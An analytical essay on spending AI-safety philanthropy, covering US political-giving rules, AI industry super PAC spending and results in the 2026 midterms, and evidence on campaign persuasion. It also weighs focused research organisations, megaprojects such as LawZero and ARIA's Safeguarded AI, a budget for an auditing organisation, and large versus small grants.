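In the United States, what a gift can pay for depends on who receives it.

| Recipient | Supporting candidates | Lobbying | Rules for donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Forbidden | Allowed within limits | Gifts are deductible |
| Private foundation, also a 501(c)(3) | Forbidden | Almost entirely ruled out by a penalty tax | Gifts are deductible |
| 501(c)(4) | Allowed if it isn't the main activity | Unlimited | Gifts are not deductible, and donors can usually stay anonymous |
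| Super PAC | Unlimited, but without giving to candidates or co-ordinating with them | Not its purpose | No limit on gifts, but the public can see donors' names |
| Candidate's campaign | Its purpose | Not its purpose | $3,500 per person per election in 2025–26, with names public |

Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it cannot pay for campaigns or earmark grants for lobbying. It can fund policy research and give general support to charities that do some lobbying. Moskovitz and Tuna can make political gifts from their own money, without a tax deduction.

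The deduction matters to other donors too. If it saves a donor 35 cents per dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs the donor as much as a $650,000 gift to a 501(c)(4). The 501(c)(4) gift then has to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

Much of the money from AI labs can't go to political campaigns. The OpenAI Foundation can't fund them because it is a charity. According to Olson, Anthropic says the shares in its Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving in the US or abroad. Shares that employees have already moved into donor-advised funds can't be used for campaigns either. The money still available for campaigns is mainly the founders' shares, which they still own, and whatever employees have not pledged.

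Direct contributions depend on the number of donors rather than their wealth. A billionaire can give a candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and general election, while 1,000 employees can give a combined $7 million. Candidates also pay less than super PACs for television time close to an election, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rate. Employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents cannot contribute.

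### The money and the results in 2026

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profits before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the election spending came from two opposing networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

The super PAC Leading the Future supports light AI regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*) and planned to spend $125 million in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*). Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among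 the biggest donors.

Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The company says in *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (2026) that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. This condition has less effect than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for public education and policy work, which frees other donors' money for elections.

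Anthropic's staff gave much less. Transformer reported that by March, employees had contributed $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates who favour AI regulation. Chief executive Dario Amodei and five employees later gave over $2.2 million to Public First's super PAC, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). Those sums may be a poor guide to giving in 2028, the first federal election after most employees can sell their shares.

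AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. These are some of the races, based on Stan's figures and on the results in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026):

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Alex Bores from Public First, over $8.1 million against him from Leading the Future | Bores lost |
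| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against the Republican Gabe Evans, $977,000 from another pro-regulation group for the Democrat Manny Rutinel in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama's 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
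| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary, $612,000 against her later from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for the Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. Estimates of what the two sides spent on his race range from $21 million to more than $29 million. Public First, which supported Bores, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which opposed him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not keep a supporter of regulation from winning. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending had "really served to elevate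 the issue of AI".

After the primaries, the industry network became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It had just over $20 million left at the end, so it had more money than it wanted to spend on the available races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

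A super PAC can make its record look better by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, reported success in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing candidates. Crypto groups spent $64 million in Ohio to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

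It is also hard to tell from a list of wins and losses what the money caused, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, who took control of Congress. By PaidForPolitics' count, all of the $281.5 million that the Democratic group WinSenate spent on the general election backed winners, compared with 3% of the $345.1 million from SLF PAC, its Republican counterpart. Differences in the quality of their advertising do not explain a gap that large. For the same reason, Rutinel's victory is weak evidence that Public First's money works, and Graham's defeat is weak evidence that Leading the Future's doesn't.

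### What campaign money buys

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives a campaign's message. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that letters, calls, visits and other direct contact have no effect on which candidate voters choose in a general election. Early contact sometimes worked, but the effect faded before election day. Few of the experiments tested television or online advertising, so the evidence is weakest for the methods super PACs spend most on.

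Later research on advertising found small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential race (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, 2020). Seeing an advertisement raised support for the candidate it favoured by an average of about 0.7 percentage points, measured soon afterwards. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw compared places that had received different amounts of television advertising (*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, 2022). They found much larger effects than in presidential races when the race was for a lower office, probably because voters know less about the candidates in those races.

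Primaries should be easier to influence for a similar reason. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, but the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party and many are unknown. Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help people decide. Turnout is also lower in primaries, so each vote counts for more.

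The following calculation shows how much this could matter if a super PAC spends $3 million on a race between two evenly matched candidates and the other side doesn't respond. The voter numbers, effects and forecasting errors are assumptions, and the general-election effect is more optimistic than Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero.

| | General election | Primary |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 300,000 | 80,000 |
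| Share who switch to the favoured candidate | 0.5% | 3% |
| Votes gained | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Cost per vote | $2,000 | $1,250 |
| Change in the margin | 1 point | 6 points |
| Typical error in forecasting the margin | 5 points | 12 points |
| Rise in the chance of winning | 8 points | 19 points |
| Cost per additional seat, on average | $38 million | $16 million |

The margin changes by twice the share of voters who switch, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The last row divides $3 million by the rise in the chance of winning. If only 0.1% of voters switched in the general election, a vote would cost $10,000 and a seat about $190 million. In a safe seat, the money would have almost no chance of changing the result, though it might earn the winner's goodwill.

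Even in primaries, where votes are cheap, spending does not guarantee a win. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had worked on AI governance and pandemic policy, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million to support him. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas. He received roughly 13,000 votes, so even if the spending won him every one of them, the super PAC paid about $800 per vote.

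The money became a campaign issue. Rival candidates attacked a cryptocurrency billionaire's interest in an Oregon district, and they jointly protested when the House Democrats' main super PAC also spent about $1 million on Flynn. His defeat suggests that more spending can hurt a candidate when voters start asking why an outsider is paying for so many advertisements, though it is only one case and Protect Our Future backed winners elsewhere that year. To avoid this, donors could spend less on each candidate and choose people who already have local support.

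Improving advertisements may help more than buying more of them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed a large archive of tests that campaigns had run on their own advertisements. Some advertisements persuaded people considerably more than others, and general rules about content did not reliably predict which. A campaign can therefore gain by testing several versions before it buys airtime, because testing costs far less than airtime.

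### Whether advocacy is short of money

Some people who work in AI policy and communications argue that new donors should favour advocacy because research already has large funders. Legal rules support part of this argument because they limit who can fund political work. The field's largest donors give mostly through charities and foundations, many smaller donors want a tax deduction, and foreigners cannot spend money on US elections. Public First Action's $80 million was less than 5% of what philanthropists are expected to give AI safety this year. Advocates also need money at particular times, such as before a vote in Congress.

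Advocacy's small budget doesn't prove that the next dollar would do more good there than in research. One reason for doubt is that opponents respond by raising money of their own. Public First was founded to counter Leading the Future, and its organisers say that anger at the industry's spending brought in donations, including $20 million in ten days in June. In a simple model of such contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If both sides spend $10 million, each has a 50% chance. If one side adds $10 million, its chance rises to 67%, but if the other side does the same, both return to 50% after spending an extra $20 million between them.

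The best argument for spending something comes from the same model. In it, a side that spends nothing against an opponent's $10 million has no chance, so its first million is worth far more than its eleventh. Spending also has effects outside the race. A legislator who sees Bores face $8 million in attacks may avoid writing an AI bill, unless Public First can credibly promise help. That promise could be worth more than any single seat, though nobody has measured its value. The sensible budget is then enough to make the promise believable, which may be much less than donors could give.

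Backlash is another risk. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and the Democrat who beat Graham called her "Data Center Darline". Public First has avoided the worst of this anger because it wants stricter rules. But its largest known donor, Anthropic, also needs data centres, which an opponent could easily point out. Both networks also avoided the subject by mostly leaving AI out of their television and online advertisements, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Such advertisements may elect a friendly candidate, but they give the winner no mandate to regulate AI.

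Guardrails Alliance campaigned openly on AI. It backed Abdul El-Sayed, who called for a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, and won Michigan's Senate race. Many other Democrats also won, so his victory shows at most that the message did not make him lose.

Success with one party could also cost the field support in the other. In the closest races in November, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Sean Spicer, once Trump's press secretary, argues in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that his party should write Trump's AI accord into law to win the issue back by 2028. ABC News reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) that a Democratic group has begun an effort to answer voters' worries about AI. Safety advocates would benefit if the parties competed to look tough on AI,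 but if one party defended safeguards and the other opposed them, every law would depend on the next election. Public First supports candidates from both parties partly to prevent this, but the White House's sharp criticism of effective altruism shows how quickly donors' identities can become a partisan issue.

Political spending could damage research groups' credibility. Transformer quotes a warning that opponents could portray organisations funded by AI company staff as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". An evaluator such as METR is useful only if both parties and rival companies trust its results. Donors can reduce the risk by keeping research and political groups separate, with different staff and boards. This protects a research group's independence more than its reputation, since reporters can still see when the same people fund both.

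### Groups that want a pause

The shortage of money may be worst for groups that want to stop or pause AI development. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because "they serve Anthropic's interests". An Effective Altruism Forum commenter predicted that donors from the AI industry would hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them". According to Transformer, MIRI, a research institute that favours a halt, and the campaign group Evitable are also unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic stock.

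The conflict of interest is real, because a pause would reduce the value of the shares that finance the gifts. Coefficient Giving's main donors have also held a stake in Anthropic. But a funder without shares might reject these groups too, because it expects a pause to fail, prefers other rules, or doubts a particular organisation's management. Outsiders cannot infer the motive from a refusal alone. Coefficient Giving could answer the accusation more convincingly by explaining what a pause campaign would have to achieve to win a grant. Pause advocates also have other possible funders, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund counts restricting AI among its aims, and the November results suggest that small donors might pay for a popular cause.

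### Lobbying and work outside the United States

If most voters already want safeguards, persuading more of them may matter less than getting officials to act. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. People who oppose a local data centre don't necessarily support tests for dangerous models, so advocates still have to connect public opposition to a particular law. Lobbyists do this by drafting text, finding sponsors and answering objections.

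*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the richer side had little advantage on average, while existing policy usually survived. Advocates of a new federal AI safety law have to overcome this bias towards existing policy. Defending state laws such as the RAISE Act may cost less than passing a new federal one, because Leading the Future needs Congress to act to override them.

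Lobbying can't absorb as much money as advertising. A team of 50 experienced policy staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $15 million a year, less than the two networks spent on Bores's primary. Finding 50 people who know both Congress and AI would be harder than funding them, so lobbying faces the same shortage of experienced staff that political spending seemed to avoid.

Other countries leave even less room for large political spending. In the UK, non-party campaign groups can spend less than £1 million nationally in the year before a general election. In the European Union, Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in October 2025, when new transparency rules took effect. Policy groups in London and Brussels can still brief officials, comment on draft rules and help regulators understand the technology. Much of that work qualifies as charitable, so foundations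 can pay for it. A few million dollars could double the size of a small policy group in Brussels, but in the United States it buys a short advertising campaign in one House race.

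## Focused research organisations and very large projects

A donor who wants to give $50 million to research but has few grantmakers to help can start one organisation large enough to use the money. A focused research organisation (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit with a full-time team that builds one defined scientific tool, dataset or system. According to MIT, the idea came from researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory who were mostly working to map the brain. One of them, Adam Marblestone, described the idea with several colleagues in *Nature* in January 2022. They wanted to support projects that "fall between the cracks of what startups, academia and other organizations do", according to Forbes' *Why Billionaires Ken Griffin and Eric Schmidt Are Spending $50 Million*.

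FAS's *Emerging Technology* explains that the gap exists because universities reward publishable results more than large engineering projects, while companies earn little from tools that everyone can use for free. An FRO also differs from a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, where one manager directs several outside teams. *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that DARPA projects last three to five years.

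| | Who does the work | How long it lasts | Who decides | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | A professor, students and postdocs | Decades, on grants of a few years | The professor | Papers and trained researchers |
| Start-up | Employees, often with equity | As long as investors or customers pay | Founders and investors | Something to sell |
| DARPA programme | Outside teams under contract | 3–5 years | The programme manager | A new capability |
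| FRO | 10–30 full-time staff | 3–7 years | Founders and a board | A tool or dataset for others |

*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, by Marblestone and Gamick, is the source for the staff numbers and term of an FRO, and gives a total budget of $20 million to $50 million. In 2021 Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches FROs. Its staff ask scientists which missing tool holds their field back, and drop any idea that a laboratory or company could carry out. They then help each FRO's founders set a budget and raise as much of it as possible at the start, because a fast-moving team can't easily stop to raise more.

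Each FRO plans early for what happens after it ends, when a permanent foundation, a government body or a company may take over its tool. Convergent also gives every team a committee of experts who look for future users, since a working prototype does little for a field if nobody adopts it.

Convergent first used fixed numerical milestones, as DARPA does, but found that teams could not predict the right ones years ahead. It now advises teams to keep a long-term aim, set points at which they would abandon the project, and revise their near-term goals several times a year.

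Marblestone and Gamick think perhaps 100 to 200 problems in all of science currently suit an FRO. Funding every one would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion in total, while the highest estimate for new AI safety money was $8 billion a year. An FRO that spends $35 million over five years uses $7 million a year. Donors would have to fund over 140 of them at once to spend $1 billion a year. With 20 staff each, they would employ about 2,900 people, twice as many as the dedicated AI safety organisations employ now.

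### From FROs to megaprojects

In 2021, when donors had more money than there were projects to fund, effective altruists began to debate which projects could eventually spend $100 million a year. They called these megaprojects, and $100 million a year is a convenient threshold. Even the most expensive FRO falls well below it, at $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year. But an incubator could reach it. Convergent launched almost a dozen FROs in four years, or about three a year. If it kept up that rate, and each FRO lasted five years and spent $7 million a year, 15 would run at once and together spend $105 million a year.

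Choosing projects by budget can reward expensive plans. A $100 million project that does half as much good per dollar as a $10 million project still does five times as much good in total. But the larger project is the better choice only if the extra $90 million would otherwise go unspent or fund something worse.

### What has happened to the money

Convergent's teams have produced some results. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute has described methods for analysing the proteins in nearly 30 times as many samples at once. Convergent also chose early on to support Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, and AI systems now use it to prove theorems. E11 Bio is still building an imaging system meant to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. Marblestone and Gamick report that the first FROs are now moving into their next form, so the model seems to be working roughly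 as they planned. But they run Convergent, and their article describes no FRO that failed. An outside review that included the weakest teams would be better evidence.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) changed the direction of its programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. The programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and will end in late 2027, an average of about £17 million a year. ARIA originally planned to use AI in areas such as energy networks, with a "gatekeeper" that would let a system act only if a proof showed its actions were safe enough. It intended to give £18 million, nearly a third of the money, to one non-profit that would develop the necessary machine-learning methods. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

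ARIA stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before the deadline. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. The new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but still had some left for applications.

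ARIA could not spend £18 million on the work it had planned, which some would call a failure to absorb money. But it would have been worse to pay a team for three years to build something that AI companies were about to produce. ARIA could change its mind cheaply because it had paid for proposals before committing the larger sum, though the teams that wrote those proposals bore much of the cost.

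LawZero is the largest of these cases. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit in June 2025 with about US$30 million from philanthropists. Canada and Germany announced in September that they would provide up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), according to LawZero (2026). LawZero would have to spend that within about two years to count as a megaproject. Part of the money will go towards an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

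LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system that predicts what is true without pursuing goals of its own. Its first use would be to estimate the chance that another AI's action will cause harm, and to block the action if that chance is too high. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports that the organisation released a paper in July with a mathematical safety case for the design. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Donors and governments have therefore committed most of the money before seeing whether the system works at scale.

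LawZero had roughly 30 employees in early 2026 and wanted more than 200, according to *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026). Even if it doubled its staff every year, reaching 200 would take almost three years. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to the alignment group Resolution is similar in size and also too recent to judge.

### What different projects need

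People in the field have proposed large projects of several kinds, and money helps some of them much faster than others.

| Project | What money buys quickly | What takes longer | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure facilities for studying dangerous models | Buildings, chips, guards | Security specialists, developers' consent | Permanent institute |
| Independent auditing of AI companies | Offices, use of models | Experienced auditors, access to the companies | Several competing organisations |
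| Technology to verify international agreements | Test chips, laboratory space | Hardware engineers, governments willing to use it | FRO, then a public body |
| Formal methods | Use of AI models that write proofs | People who can specify what "safe" means | FRO |
| Large-scale interpretability | Chips | Research leads with a question worth a large experiment | Programme with several teams |

Verification technology and formal methods suit FROs best because a team can build a defined product and then hand it over. Convergent and ARIA have invited proposals for FROs in such areas. Of nearly 100 applicants, five founding teams entered a six-month residency. Their ideas include hardware for governing AI. Marblestone and Gamick expect at least one new FRO to result.

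Formal methods have worked on real systems. In an earlier DARPA programme, attackers failed to break verified software components, including some on a manned helicopter. But larger pieces of software have required far more human effort to verify, and Ammann hopes that AI agents will change this. Even if they do, people will have to decide what the software must never do and check that the formal specification captures it.

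### A $100 million auditing organisation

Coefficient Giving wants someone to start more specialised auditors. The following rough budget is for an organisation that tests frontier models and inspects companies' safeguards. The salaries include taxes and benefits and are close to what METR and AI companies pay.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audit leads | 20 at $600,000 | $12 million |
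| Evaluators and engineers | 100 at $400,000 | $40 million |
| Security specialists | 20 at $400,000 | $8 million |
| Legal, policy and operations staff | 40 at $250,000 | $10 million |
| Computing | 500 H100s all year, plus $5 million for model use | $18 million |
| Secure offices and equipment | Rough allowance | $12 million |
| **Total** | **180 staff** | **$100 million** |

The organisation could rent the chips and offices within months. The audit leads would limit how fast it could expand, because each of them plans an audit, supervises five evaluators and decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The total budget is $5 million per lead.

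Suppose the founder can hire four people who are ready to lead audits, and the organisation then trains enough of its own staff to increase their number by 50% a year. It would spend $20 million in its first year, $30 million in its second, $45 million in its third and about $68 million in its fourth. Its annual spending would not reach $100 million until the fifth year. A donor who gave $100 million a year from the start would have given $400 million by the end of the fourth year, and the organisation would have spent about $160 million of it.

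Higher pay could speed this up by attracting more leads at the start. With eight instead of four, the organisation would reach full size about 20 months earlier. Paying all eight twice the planned salary would cost an extra $4.8 million in the first year, a small amount for that gain. However, the four extra leads probably already work for other evaluators, government institutes or AI companies. Hiring them from METR would move audits from one organisation to another, and an auditor who still owned Anthropic shares could not credibly inspect Anthropic.

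The companies also have to let auditors in. If only three developers agree to full inspections, 20 audit teams will soon have too little to do, however much money the organisation has. A law requiring audits could therefore increase the organisation's capacity more than another donation would.

### Who will start these projects

None of this can begin without a founder to recruit those first leads and persuade the companies to co-operate. Coefficient Giving itself recruits founders for the dozens of projects that lack one, including work on better ways to monitor AI models' written reasoning. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser writes that grantmakers can find more founders by searching for longer, and that many of the successes so far came from people outside the team's immediate networks. If that continues, the shortage of founders is partly due to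 too little searching. But the best-known candidates are usually the easiest to find, so each further founder may take longer to find.

Good scientists also don't always make good founders. Some leaders of Convergent's FROs have struggled to make important decisions quickly, release imperfect results and manage a growing team. Convergent now recommends that they have executive coaches and hire operational and technical managers from industry early.

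Evan Miyazono would divide the founder's job further, because he considers strategy and execution largely separate skills. In an essay excerpted in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, he argues that investors look for start-ups, policymakers for laws and researchers for research projects, so problems that need a mixture of these remain unsolved. He suggests that a "field strategist" could work out what such a problem needs, and someone else could build the organisation.

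If he is right, the field has many more potential founders than it seems to. Suppose that among 100 able candidates, ten are good strategists, ten are good executives, and only one is both. These candidates could start only one project if every founder had to be both, but they could start ten if people could work in pairs.

The objection is that a strategy may be impossible to hand over. Sam Altman reportedly holds this view about start-ups, though projects that create public goods may differ. Plans change once work begins, and an executive who doesn't know why the strategist rejected an alternative may return to it at the first setback. ARIA did hand over a programme when Ammann replaced Dalrymple, but she had worked on it since before it began and had effectively been running it alongside him, according to ARIA. That suggests a handover can work between people who developed a strategy together,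 but it is little evidence that a stranger could take over a written plan.

The value of a handover also depends on what the executive would otherwise do. Say a strategist could either run one project, worth 1, or design four for executives who would each achieve 0.6, for a total of 2.4. If each executive gives up safety work worth 0.5, the net gain from the four projects is only 0.4, and the strategist should run one project alone. Handing over is better if the executives' other work is worth less than 0.35 each. This favours recruiting experienced managers from outside the field, whose present jobs contribute little to AI safety.

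### A few large grants or many small ones

Large grants save grantmakers' time. If a $100 million grant takes eight weeks to investigate and a $2 million grant takes two, granting $1 billion takes 80 weeks of work with large grants and 1,000 with small ones. At 40 working weeks per grantmaker, doing this in a year would require two grantmakers for the large grants or 25 for the small ones. At the top of Coefficient Giving's pay range, the extra 23 would cost about $7 million a year, less than 1% of the money granted. So if a funder can hire them, small grants need to be only slightly better to justify the extra staff.

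If there are too few grantmakers to give the money out in small grants this year, the alternative to a large grant may be waiting another year. Under the earlier assumptions about powerful AI, a dollar loses 16% of its value in that time. A large grant now is therefore better than small grants next year if it does more than 84% as much good per dollar as small grants would now. This is the strongest argument for large grants, but it depends on the shortage of grantmakers continuing.

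FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, makes a different case for concentrating funding. Warren Weaver, who took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932, believed that money spread over many fields would achieve little in any of them. He put about 80% of the division's budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel Prize winners, and the foundation had funded 15 of them, on average about 20 years before their prizes.

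We can learn little from one very successful funder about how often such bets succeed, because historians seldom write about funders who spent two decades on a field that produced few results. Weaver also supported many scientists within one field, as an AI safety donor could do by funding 50 interpretability groups. His success is therefore a better argument for specialised funders than for giving $100 million to one organisation.

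A funder with only a few grants is also more exposed to bad luck. If ten large, independent projects each have an even chance of success, there is about a 5% chance that two or fewer succeed. With 500 such projects, a success rate of 20% or less would almost never happen. The funder's errors may also be larger, because one mistaken idea about which research matters can misdirect a tenth of the budget.

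Feedback is also slow. In Weaver's first five years, many key experiments failed or barely worked, and according to FreakTakes, most foundations today would lose patience or fire the person responsible. But patience can also keep a bad project going, and a donor who expects powerful AI within five years can't wait two decades to find out whether a project is any good. Small grants give earlier evidence about people and methods, though they can't show whether an organisation of 200 people would work.

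Large projects can be politically difficult to close. Canada's AI minister has presented LawZero as a way to strengthen the country's independence in AI. If LawZero's Scientist AI disappointed, the government would have to admit an expensive mistake and answer for lost jobs, while a foundation could quietly decline to renew a $2 million grant. An FRO's fixed term makes closure easier because staff expect it from the start.

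Paying in stages, as with milestones for smaller grants, would limit these losses. If five of ten $100 million projects fail, a funder that pays in full at the start loses $500 million. A funder that first pays each project $10 million, and recognises half the failures before paying the rest, loses about $275 million. Staged payment takes more grantmaker time than a single cheque, and a team that may lose 90% of its money after a year will find it harder to recruit senior people.

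A large project may weaken smaller groups by hiring their staff. LawZero needs about 170 more people to reach 200. If half of them came from dedicated AI safety organisations, those groups would lose 85 staff, or about 6% of their workforce, probably including some of their best supervisors. Such moves are sometimes worthwhile, for instance when two small teams are duplicating each other's work. To judge whether they were, a funder could ask large grantees each year where their new staff came from and what happened to the projects those people left.
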